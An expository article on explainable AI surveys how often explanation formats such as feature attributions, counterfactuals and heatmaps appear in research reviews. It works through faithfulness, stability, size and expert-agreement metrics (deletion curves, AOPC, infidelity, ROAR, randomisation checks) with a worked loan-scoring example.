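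Nauta and colleagues also count some papers under more than one explanation type, so their percentages total about 145. The three attribution types sum to 69 per cent, but a paper that produces both scores and a heatmap is counted twice, so the true share of papers with some kind of feature attribution could be anywhere from 27 to 69 per cent.

The samples also differ. In Nauta and colleagues' sample, 41 per cent of the methods worked on images and 75 per cent explained neural networks, both of which tend to raise the share of heatmaps. Islam and colleagues organised their review around application domains and searched bibliographic databases instead of a fixed list of conferences. Vilone and Longo, who devised the classes that Islam and colleagues used, excluded studies that only applied existing methods to a specific problem, partly to keep the number of articles manageable.

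Search rules can exclude important work. The paper that introduced integrated gradients, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, appeared at one of the twelve conferences in 2017, but its title contains none of Nauta and colleagues' search words. Wachter and colleagues published their proposal for counterfactual explanations in a law journal, so a search of computer-science conferences could not find it.

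A more basic limitation is that Nauta and colleagues counted each new method once, however widely it was later used. SHAP therefore counts the same as a method that nobody used again. Their figures show which formats researchers were proposing up to 2020, but finding out which formats people encounter requires a different kind of review.

### Content and presentation

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring use. It reviews the screens and other interfaces through which people receive explanations, and follows DARPA, the American defence research agency, in distinguishing between generating an explanation and presenting it. The team's searches in the second half of 2024 returned 7,084 results, from which they selected 146 papers published since 2013. Every paper had to include a study with users, so the review omits methods that researchers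 never tried on people.

Because the review records the method and the presentation separately, it gives two rankings:

| Method | Papers | Presentation | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 32 | Visual | 76 |
| Counterfactuals | 28 | Text | 50 |
| Shapley values | 27 | Natural language | 6 |
| Prototypes and similar cases | 19 | Audio | 3 |
| Decision rules | 14 | Tangible objects | 2 |
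| Saliency maps | 12 | Video | 1 |

Feature attribution is again the most common format, and its lead is larger than the table suggests because Shapley values are also a form of feature importance. Between 32 and 59 papers used at least one of the two, depending on how many used both. Counterfactuals, which don't appear in Nauta and colleagues' percentages, come second here. The most common visual presentations were heatmaps, bar charts and trend lines. Saliency maps rank low partly because the interfaces handled tabular data far more often than images (61 papers versus 26).

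*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) has a similar ranking for a single field. Feature importance appeared in 58 studies, explanations that describe the dataset in 20, examples in 14, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. Feature attribution's lead therefore doesn't depend on one review's categories or choice of venues, although the size of the lead does.

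Content and presentation can vary independently, which matters for user studies. The bank could show the applicant's SHAP values as three bars, three cells in shades of red, or a sentence. The bars make it easy to see that income lowered the score more than debt did. The shaded cells show roughly the same thing, but few people could read −20 and −15 off them. A sentence can include "compared with an average applicant", which charts often leave out, but it would become unreadable with thirty features.

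Suppose a researcher shows some participants a SHAP bar chart and others a counterfactual written as a sentence, and the second group does better. The counterfactual may have been more useful, or people may find sentences easier than charts. To tell which, the researcher would have to write the SHAP values as a sentence too, or show the counterfactual as a chart.

The same format can also show different things. Nauta and colleagues classify maps of attribution, sensitivity, attention and the activity of a network's units as heatmaps, and these all look much alike. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), which reviewed papers from January 2020 to early 2024, found that attention-based techniques were the most common way to explain models that combine kinds of data such as images and text. Researchers have questioned the faithfulness of attention weights, and a reader could easily mistake a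 picture of them for a Grad-CAM heatmap.

*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tries to keep the two apart by crossing its 12 categories with four kinds of output: visual, textual, numerical and rule-based. It marks each combination as researched, open or currently unfeasible. Some of these ratings are hard to accept. The review rules out textual explanations for decision trees, though a loan officer could read each branch aloud. It also rules out anything but visual output for heatmaps. A heatmap is visual by definition, but someone can still describe the scores behind it in words. Because the category "heatmap" is already a presentation, crossing it with a second list of presentations produces impossible combinations.

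The review also warns that an open cell may only mean that none of the 40 reviews mentioned the combination. For example, it had marked heatmaps for tree ensembles, such as random forests, as unexplored, but a paper on that combination turned up while the article was in peer review.

### Have language models changed the mix?

No review has repeated Nauta and colleagues' count with the same categories and venues, so there is no proper before-and-after comparison. The survey with the most similar venues, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, covers 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. Nauta and colleagues kept 119 papers from the same three conferences over seven years. Part of the increase comes from the search, since Moshkovitz and colleagues looked for their keywords in abstracts instead of titles. They also used a language model, Gemini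 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's aims, methods and contributions, rather than sorting papers by format.

The interface review counts only six papers that used natural language, which suggests that the effect was still small in research published by the end of 2024. It counts ordinary text separately, in 50 papers, so the figure of six is a poor measure of how often interfaces used words.

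Interest in text explanations has grown since then. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) surveys the use of language models for explanation. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) cites a systematic review by Silvestri and colleagues that covers only narratives written by language models, and lists such work for graphs, images and tables. Text's share may not have risen, though, because work on the other formats may have grown just as quickly.

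Much of this work presents the output of an existing method in a new way. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) describes a move from templates to language models for putting attributions into words, with applications from energy forecasting to chemistry. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a procedure in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 receives the features with the highest SHAP scores and writes an explanation of them. LangXAI, one of the systems covered in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), uses a model that handles both images and text to describe an explanation's visualisation.

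Whether this changes the mix of formats depends on how a review classifies them. If it classifies by appearance, a SHAP chart with added written commentary moves from visual to mixed, and a narrative that replaces the chart counts as textual. If it classifies by content, both are still feature attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude template sentences from natural-language explanations because a template only rewords an existing explanation, but they include text that a language model generates after the prediction. A language model's retelling of SHAP values fits both descriptions, so their scheme doesn't quite settle how to classify it.

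One way to decide would be to check whether the language model added claims beyond the attribution scores. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that narratives written directly from attribution values can turn an attribution into a statement about causes. A text that only restates the scores is a feature attribution in words, so the tests for feature attributions apply. Those tests would miss any added claim, which would need a separate check.

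## Measuring faithfulness without people

Researchers don't know how a large neural network reached its output, so they can't easily check an explanation of it. Most computed tests of faithfulness therefore change something, such as the input, the model's weights or the training labels, and check whether the result fits the explanation. Others use models so simple that the correct explanation is known in advance.

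### Deletion and insertion

If an explanation has correctly identified the features that mattered most, replacing those features should change the output quickly. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as the average, and run the model again.
3. Do the same with the next feature, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue until nothing of the original input remains.

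The successive outputs form the deletion curve. For the refused loan applicant, SHAP ranks income first, then debt, then years in the job:

| Order of replacement | Start | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, years (SHAP) | 10 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 35 |
| Years, debt, income (reverse) | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 30 |

The faster the score rises, the better the ranking identifies the reasons for the refusal. The applicant passes 40 points at the second step in SHAP's order, but only at the third in the reverse order. Both curves start at 10 and end at 55, so they differ only at the steps in between. A random order has an expected mean score of 32.5, and the best possible ranking beats that by only 2.5 points.

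The usual summary of the curve is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [ s(x₀) − s(xₖ) ], for k from 0 to L

Here s is the model's support for the output being explained, x₀ is the original input, xₖ is the input after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. Support for a refusal falls as the loan score rises. Making the replacements in SHAP's order therefore gives differences of 0, 20, 35 and 45, and an AOPC of 25. The reverse order gives an AOPC of 20.

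*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposes repeating the test with the least relevant regions replaced first, then averaging the gap between the two curves. For the loan, the gap is 5. The paper points out that this number reflects the quality of the model's scoring function and the removal procedure as well as the heatmap.

Insertion works in the opposite direction. The software starts from an empty input and restores the most important features first, so a good ranking makes the output recover quickly. According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), the standard practice for images is to set deleted pixels to zero but to start insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph. With text, some researchers count changed predictions instead of tracking a probability. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only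 LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5 per cent of a text at a time and records how often the prediction flips. In the loan example, a flip count would show only that one order reaches 40 points a step earlier.

Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce heatmaps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. As expected, it outperformed other methods on that measure, on average, so its good results on other metrics are better evidence for the method. Møller and colleagues also show that a single ranking of features can be ideal at every step only if the best set of each size contains the best smaller set. This may not hold when features work in combination, because the best pair may exclude the best single feature.

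### Testing the numbers as well as the order

Deletion curves use only the ranking, so SHAP values of −20, −15 and −10 would produce the same curve as −100, −2 and −1. Other metrics also test the size of the scores. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which compares each feature's score with the change in output from altering that feature. The estimate ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores and the changes match perfectly.

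Explanation infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, treats the scores as a forecast. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write it in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*:

INFD = E[ ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

To compute infidelity, the software draws random changes I to the input, multiplies each by the feature scores φ to predict its effect on the model's output, and compares the prediction with the actual effect. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is best.

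These metrics can give conflicting results even for the loan formula. Ranking the features by the absolute values of their gradients (2, −3 and 5) reverses SHAP's order.

| Metric | SHAP values | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the deletion curve (higher is better) | 35 | 30 |
| Correlation with the effect of replacement, ignoring signs (1 is best) | 1 | −0.98 |
| Squared error for one unit less debt (0 is best) | 144 | 0 |

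Reducing debt by one unit raises the score by 3 points, as the gradient predicts. Wrongly reading SHAP's −15 as an effect per unit would predict a rise of 15 points, for an error of 12 and a squared error of 144. The gradient's correlation of −0.98 is just as sensitive to how it is calculated, and would rise to 0.37 if the calculation kept the signs.

Both explanations are correct. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from the average gives the gradient exactly (for debt, −15 / 5 = −3), so they contain the same information in different units. A researcher who ran only the deletion test would conclude that SHAP was faithful and the gradient was as bad as possible. Running only the infidelity test would lead to the opposite conclusion.

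### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, an explanation is often a rationale, a selection of words without scores. DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark made two measures standard:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

R is the rationale and s is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower that probability. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to support the prediction. Both measures favour long rationales, and selecting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of words.

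In the original loan formula, the effect of replacing some of the features and the effect of replacing the rest always add up to 45 points, so a set of features that does well on one measure also does well on the other.

But suppose another bank refuses anyone with either a low income or a large debt, and an applicant has both. The low income alone is enough for a refusal, so its sufficiency is perfect. Raising the income wouldn't change the decision, because the debt would remain, so its comprehensiveness is zero. If the bank refused only people with both problems, raising the income would be enough for approval, but a low income alone would no longer be enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

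### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to all these tests is that an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with grey holes in it might confuse a classifier even if the holes cover nothing important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived, but the original network had not been trained on such pictures.

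Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) warn in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that a method could exploit this weakness and get a good deletion score by picking pixels whose removal creates strange artefacts. Conversely, correlated features can make a good explanation score badly, because when one is removed, the model can use another and its output barely changes.

One response is to use more natural replacements. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared deleting words with infilling, which replaces them with words from other texts. They also compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same length, and defined its win rate as the share of those selections that it beat.

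Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. If the explanation is "gorgeous" and "seductive", and the software deletes everything else, the probability is 0.72. The two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79 per cent, of the original signal, and the explanation has a win rate of 92 per cent. With infilling, the text becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The probability drops to 0.61, the preserved signal to 39 per cent and the win rate to 68 per cent, though the explanation and the model haven't changed.

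Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with infilling on seven language models and four English datasets. They required a win rate of 55 per cent as evidence of faithfulness. For attention-based explanations, switching from deletion to infilling moved 5 of the 28 model-dataset combinations across that threshold. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent. On long film reviews, infilling usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves very little text.

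With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random words. About half of the 18 had win rates between 45 and 50 per cent, which is close to guessing, and only two were below 40. Among the clear failures, gradient explanations sometimes picked words such as "a" and "movie" over the adjectives that carried the sentiment. A comprehensiveness score with no random baseline might not have revealed this.

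### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top share of pixels, for example 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

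Because the new model was trained on damaged images, the damage itself should no longer cause errors. Hooker and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone and the useful ones began to be removed.

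They then tested 18 versions of common attribution methods on three large image collections, which required 540 altered datasets and five training runs for each. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal, and no better than a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad's averaging did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, both did far better than random.

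One flaw in ROAR, which its inventors acknowledge, is that the retrained model may use different features from the original, even though it has the same architecture. The bank in the earlier example scores applicants by income alone, although rent follows income exactly in its data. A faithful explanation would therefore name only income. But if a researcher deletes income from every record and retrains, the new model learns to use rent and performs just as well, so income appears not to matter. An explanation that wrongly credited rent as well could score better, because deleting both features would hurt the new model's performance. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in performance when the last of a group of redundant features is removed. That can reveal redundancy, but it doesn't show which of the features the original model used.

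Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring finished heatmaps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blurring was done without using the model, so it couldn't add information about the model, and a sound test shouldn't systematically reward it. Another filter, which spreads each high value to neighbouring pixels, improved the scores in 74 comparisons. ROAD, a later variant meant to correct other biases in ROAR, was no more resistant. The two filters improved its scores in 78 and 76 of the 81 comparisons, respectively.

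This is probably because a solid patch hides more of an object than scattered dots do. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from photographs of birds, a retrained model still had 71.0 per cent accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28.2 per cent. They didn't use the model to choose which pixels to remove in either case. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the heatmaps accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

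This casts doubt on the best results in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Those two methods may have scored best partly because of the shape of the areas they removed.

F-Fidelity is a compromise that takes less computation. It fine-tunes the existing model to handle altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this still evaluates a changed model, whereas an auditor needs to know about the one in use. The same objection applies more strongly to ROAR.

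### Randomising the model

The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues changes the network's weights and leaves the photograph unaltered. If a programmer replaced the loan formula's weights with random numbers and still got income −20, debt −15 and years −10, the explanation could not have come from the formula.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways, from the output layer downwards and one layer at a time. In a separate test they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, so the networks learned nothing that applies to new pictures. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM also changed substantially in this test. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, did as badly as Guided Backpropagation alone.

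For integrated gradients, the heatmaps before and after randomisation remained similar when the researchers ignored whether each score was positive or negative, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

An explanation of what a model has learned must pass this test, but passing doesn't show that the explanation is correct. A method that always wrongly swapped the scores for income and debt could still pass, because its scores would change when the model's weights changed.

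Random noise also passes this test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that a common measure of image similarity gives excellent scores to unrelated heatmaps, including pure noise. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well. The test can be used to reject a method, but ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change would favour the noisiest.

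Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when a network's later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the later ones can't make that surface affect the output. In the ResNet network design, extra connections carry signals past each group of layers, and randomising a layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that stayed similar would be correct. Several of these researchers had a stake in the question because they had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also does badly on the randomisation test, but their mathematical argument doesn't depend on that.

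This argument is weaker for Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly changed even after every layer had been randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a better defence. A photograph usually contains one main object, and heatmaps from trained and untrained networks may both outline it. The researchers therefore built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and produced visibly different maps for an untrained network.

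### Models with known answers

The images with two objects provide a test with a known answer. A network that names the digit correctly must be using the digit, so the heatmap should highlight it. Such tests don't need replacement values or retraining, but the answer is not always as certain as it looks.

With artificial data, a researcher knows which features predict the label but not which ones the trained model uses. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the best model uses age to correct a blood-pressure reading, even though age is unrelated to the disease. A benchmark that counted only blood pressure as correct would penalise a faithful explanation for mentioning age.

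Building the model by hand removes that uncertainty. *XAI-Units* (2025) borrows the idea of unit tests from software development, where programmers check small pieces of code against results they worked out beforehand. But since SHAP and the gradient both give correct scores for the loan formula, a benchmark also has to specify which kind of score it tests for.

Stefanowski describes experiments in which Guidotti compared explanations with known correct ones. Methods that closely matched a model's outputs could still explain those outputs incorrectly. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods missed some of the features in the true rules. Attribution methods missed or wrongly weighted some relevant features. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate uses the same features as the model.

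Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. If a method fails on a formula with three terms, that is a serious warning, because the case is easy. Success is less informative, since a large network has many redundant and interacting features that the small model lacks. Stefanowski also notes a shortage of benchmarks with carefully annotated explanations. On real photographs, such annotations usually show what people think the model should use, so comparing an explanation with them tests its plausibility.

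Known answers can also test the metrics themselves, which is a more direct check than comparing metrics with one another. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models so that, for a given answer, one explanation is known to be faithful and another is not. If a model says that Rihanna is not a researcher because she is a singer, an explanation based on the number of albums she has sold is unfaithful. The paper counts how often a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. A metric that does so about half the time is no better than chance.

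### Whether the metrics agree

The tests above reach quite different verdicts on Guided Backpropagation:

| Test | Result for Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|
| Randomised weights, ordinary photographs (Adebayo and colleagues) | Heatmaps don't change |
| Untrained network, images with two objects (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) | Heatmaps change as they should |
| Covering regions, no retraining (Binder and colleagues) | Clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients |
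| ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Worse than random pixels |

Part of this conflict is only apparent. A heatmap that mostly traces edges could do well when a researcher covers parts of a photograph, because image classifiers often rely on edges. It would still show little about how one trained network differs from another. But a developer who had run only one of these tests could have adopted or rejected the method, depending on which test it was.

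Sarpong and Commey cite a broader comparison by Tomsett and colleagues, in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another. The method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another. Some metrics also depended heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented.

A large recent study is more encouraging. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets. Among the faithfulness metrics, they found:

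- **Strong agreement** between AOPC, the gap between deletion curves, sufficiency, the Faithfulness Estimate and faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed scores of random groups of features with the effect of replacing the whole group.
- **Moderate agreement**, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65, between these and Sensitivity-n, which also tests groups of features.
- **No agreement** between these and either infidelity or monotonicity, which checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change.

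Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and a single small wobble in the curve makes it 0, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity was almost the same for nearly all the methods. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that neither metric is suitable for this kind of model.

The five metrics agree strongly partly because they were set up alike. All of them replace features and measure how the output changes, and the researchers gave them the same replacement values and the same grouping of pixels and words. Differences in these settings may partly explain the weak correlations that Tomsett and colleagues found. If the replacement values produce misleading results, they will do so for all five metrics.

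Occlusion scored as the most faithful method overall in the study, which raises a similar concern. It replaces one part of the input at a time and records the change in the output. The metrics do nearly the same thing, and they used the same replacement values. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* makes the same point about a comparable method for text, which in theory should set the upper limit on deletion and insertion scores because it directly measures the effect of erasing words. Occlusion may well be a good method, but these metrics are too similar to it to test it independently.

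Many of the differences in rank were also too small to be statistically reliable. On some metrics, most of the 13 methods were indistinguishable even when their average ranks were far apart. A claim that a new method ranks first on a faithfulness metric therefore means little without a significance test, and a comparison with random explanations is just as important. When Basu and Chakraborty applied both their own test and ERASER-style scores to written reasoning from ten leading language models, the results differed in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, only the ERASER-style score was favourable. One model had a raw score of 0.95, but its explanation beat random selections only 19 per cent of the time. The exact number of disagreements depends on the cut-offs the researchers chose, but the wide gap between this model's two results does not.

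### Choosing a metric

Shanklin and colleagues argue that it is mostly a mistake to treat such conflicts as measurement error and keep looking for the one accurate metric. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, but a list of features can be read as more than one claim. "Income and debt" could mean that the decision depended on these features, or that they were enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so both metrics can be accurate and still disagree.

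This explains the loan examples well, but not everything. When monotonicity gives nearly every explanation a zero, it fails to distinguish them. The gap between deleting words and infilling them seems to come at least partly from the model handling text with missing words poorly. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement values is part of the claim or a source of error.

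Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who introduces a metric should publish a standard card listing the metric's assumptions, its known failures, ways to game it, and what to do when it conflicts with other metrics. In their review of eleven surveys, they found that researchers rarely acknowledged or interpreted such conflicts. In their sample card, they recommend prioritizing deletion over insertion when an auditor needs to know which features a model needs.

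Legal rules sometimes narrow the choice of metric. An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues quote official guidance that the lender may not leave any of them out. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with either a low income or a large debt, and an applicant has both. A notice that mentions only income would have a perfect sufficiency score, because low income is enough for a refusal. It would score poorly on comprehensiveness, because correcting the income alone would not change the decision while the debt remained.

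## Stability, size and agreement with experts

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be hard to use. It might change completely after a tiny change in an applicant's income, list forty features, or highlight part of a scan that no doctor would look at. Researchers compute a separate metric for each of these problems, and an explanation that is wrong about the model can score well on any of them.

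### Stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), compared the change in an explanation with the change in the input:

instability(x) = max over x′ of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the input, x′ is a slightly altered copy, e is the explanation, and the double bars give the size of a difference. The software makes many altered copies, keeps those that the model classifies the same way as x, and reports the largest ratio. In the examples, LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a neural network.

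In the loan formula, the SHAP value for years in the job is 5 × (years − 4), so one more year changes it by 5. No other feature has a larger effect per unit, so the ratio for SHAP is 5. The gradient is (2, −3, 5) for every applicant, so its ratio is 0. The gradient therefore appears perfectly stable by this measure and SHAP does not, although each can be calculated from the other. If the bank recorded time in the job in months, the ratio for SHAP would drop to 3, because debt would have the largest effect per unit. The ratio is only useful for comparing explanations in the same units, with the inputs on a sensible common scale.

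A related metric, max-sensitivity, measures the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of the input, without dividing by that distance. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that the explanation can still change abruptly inside that region.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses "stability" only for changes to the input, and "robustness" for changes to the model, the data or the method's settings. It also gives a good reason to want stability. A gradient describes the model at a single point, but a reader who knows that the gradient changes little nearby also learns something about similar cases. A separate test is whether a method gives the same explanation when it is repeated on the same input. LIME can fail this test because it generates altered copies of the input at random.

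### Should an explanation be stable where the model is not?

The bank subtracts 6 points from the score of anyone with both below-average income and above-average debt. An applicant with an income of 39.9, a debt of 20 and 2 years in the job scores 23.8. With an income of 40, the penalty disappears and the score is 30. The bank refuses the loan either way, but the SHAP value for income goes from −3.2 to 0 and the value for debt from −18 to −15. The instability ratio is about 44. A faithful explanation has to change this much because the score jumps.

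Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should differ wherever the model behaves differently. They take the percentage change in the explanation and divide it by one of three quantities: the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the network's internal activations, or the change in its output. For the penalty example, the first and third versions give:

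| Change in income | Divided by change in input | Divided by change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 30.1 (penalty applies to both) | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| 39.9 to 40 (penalty disappears) | about 400 | 0.16 |

Where the penalty disappears, the input version gets more than 150 times worse and the output version only about 4 times worse. The output version is fairer to the explanation, but a percentage change from 0 is undefined, and an applicant with exactly average income can have a SHAP value of 0 for income.

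Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on data about credit, bail and income, using 50 altered copies of the data for each of 100 people. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7 per cent, when they took the model's behaviour into account. This is unsurprising because SmoothGrad averages out small differences.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that the change in an explanation is at most the change in the input times the model's sensitivity to its input times the explanation's sensitivity to the model's output. A bad stability score can come from either the model or the explanation method, so *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues against reporting stability as a property of the model alone.

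Forcing explanations to be stable can do harm. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, capping the ratio makes explanations insensitive to all small input changes, including those that change the prediction. Nauta and colleagues ask for stability only where the model's response is nearly identical, which seems the right condition. Checking only that the decision stays the same is too weak, as the two refusals show. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that existing stability measures assume a smooth model and can be problematic for other models.

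### Size

Size metrics are simple to calculate. For a decision tree, a researcher can count the questions or the leaves, for a rule the conditions, and for a text the words. For feature attributions, the usual count is the number of features whose scores exceed some threshold. Entropy avoids the need for a threshold:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is feature i's share of the total, ignoring signs. The applicant's SHAP values of −20, −15 and −10 have shares of 44, 33 and 22 per cent, so H is 1.53. Three equal scores would give 1.58, the maximum for three features, and a single non-zero score would give 0.

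Suppose a faulty method assigns all −45 points to income. The scores still add up to the gap between this applicant and the average one, and the entropy is a perfect 0, but the explanation omits the effects of debt and time in the job. Entropy can't detect this error because it is calculated without using the model.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found the same problem in experiments. They damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which of six metrics detected the damage. The metrics for complexity (entropy) and sparseness (how unequally the scores are spread) gave better scores to the damaged explanations than to the intact ones. Infidelity, a faithfulness metric, also failed when they shuffled an explanation.

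As an alternative, Selbæk and Hammer try to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. They read off the effect of each feature value, add up the effects, and compare the totals with the model's outputs for new cases. An explanation that credited only income would fail this test for an applicant with an average income and a large debt. However, across 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, which method scored best depended entirely on whether the features were related to one another.

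Even careful shortening loses information. If the bank leaves out time in the job because it has the smallest SHAP value, the explanation accounts for only 35 of the 45 points. That loss may be acceptable for a busy loan officer, since Lage and colleagues found that longer rules took more time to read. But being short is an advantage only when the explanation is compared with others that are about equally faithful.

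### Agreement with an expert's region

For images, researchers often compare a heatmap with a region that an expert has outlined. The pointing game checks whether the hottest point of the heatmap falls inside the outline, and the score is the share of images in which it does. Intersection over union (IoU) also takes the size of the region into account:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region

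Suppose a doctor's outline of a lesion fills 4 of the 49 cells in a Grad-CAM heatmap, and the highlighted area consists of those 4 cells and 5 others. The IoU is 4/9, or 0.44. If a researcher raises the threshold for highlighting so that only 3 cells remain, all inside the lesion, the IoU rises to 0.75, even though the heatmap hasn't changed. The pointing game records a hit in both cases.

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared "hard" overlap measures, which need a threshold, with "soft" ones, which use the heatmap's full range of values. Switching between them could change which of several reference regions a method appeared to match best. The two best-matching regions stayed the same more often than the single best one.

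The main problem is that the expert outlines what a person would use, which may differ from what the model uses, and a better threshold does not solve this. Nauta and colleagues cite an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow correctly shows what the model uses, yet it has almost no overlap with an outline of the animal. The low score results from a flaw in the classifier, so a developer who discarded the heatmap method because of that score would lose the method that revealed the flaw.

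A low score can also mean that the heatmap misrepresents a sound model, or that the model has found valid evidence that the expert left out. To check the first possibility, a researcher can replace the snow with grass and run the classifier again. If the prediction changes, the classifier was relying on the snow, as the heatmap indicated.

Dembinsky and colleagues mention a recommendation to score only images that the model classifies correctly and confidently. This removes some bad cases, but not the husky classifier, which labels huskies correctly whenever they are in snow. High scores can be just as misleading, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and a fixed blob in the centre of every heatmap can therefore score well without any information from the model.

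### Two catalogues of metrics

Nauta and colleagues sorted the qualities that researchers want from an explanation into twelve properties, called the Co-12 because their names all begin with "Co":

| Group | Property | What it means for the loan explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The stated reasons match the formula |
| | Completeness | No reason is missing |
| | Consistency | The same applicant gets the same explanation twice |
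| | Continuity | Nearly identical applicants get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | It shows why the bank refused instead of approving |
| | Covariate complexity | It uses terms the applicant understands, such as "debt" |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
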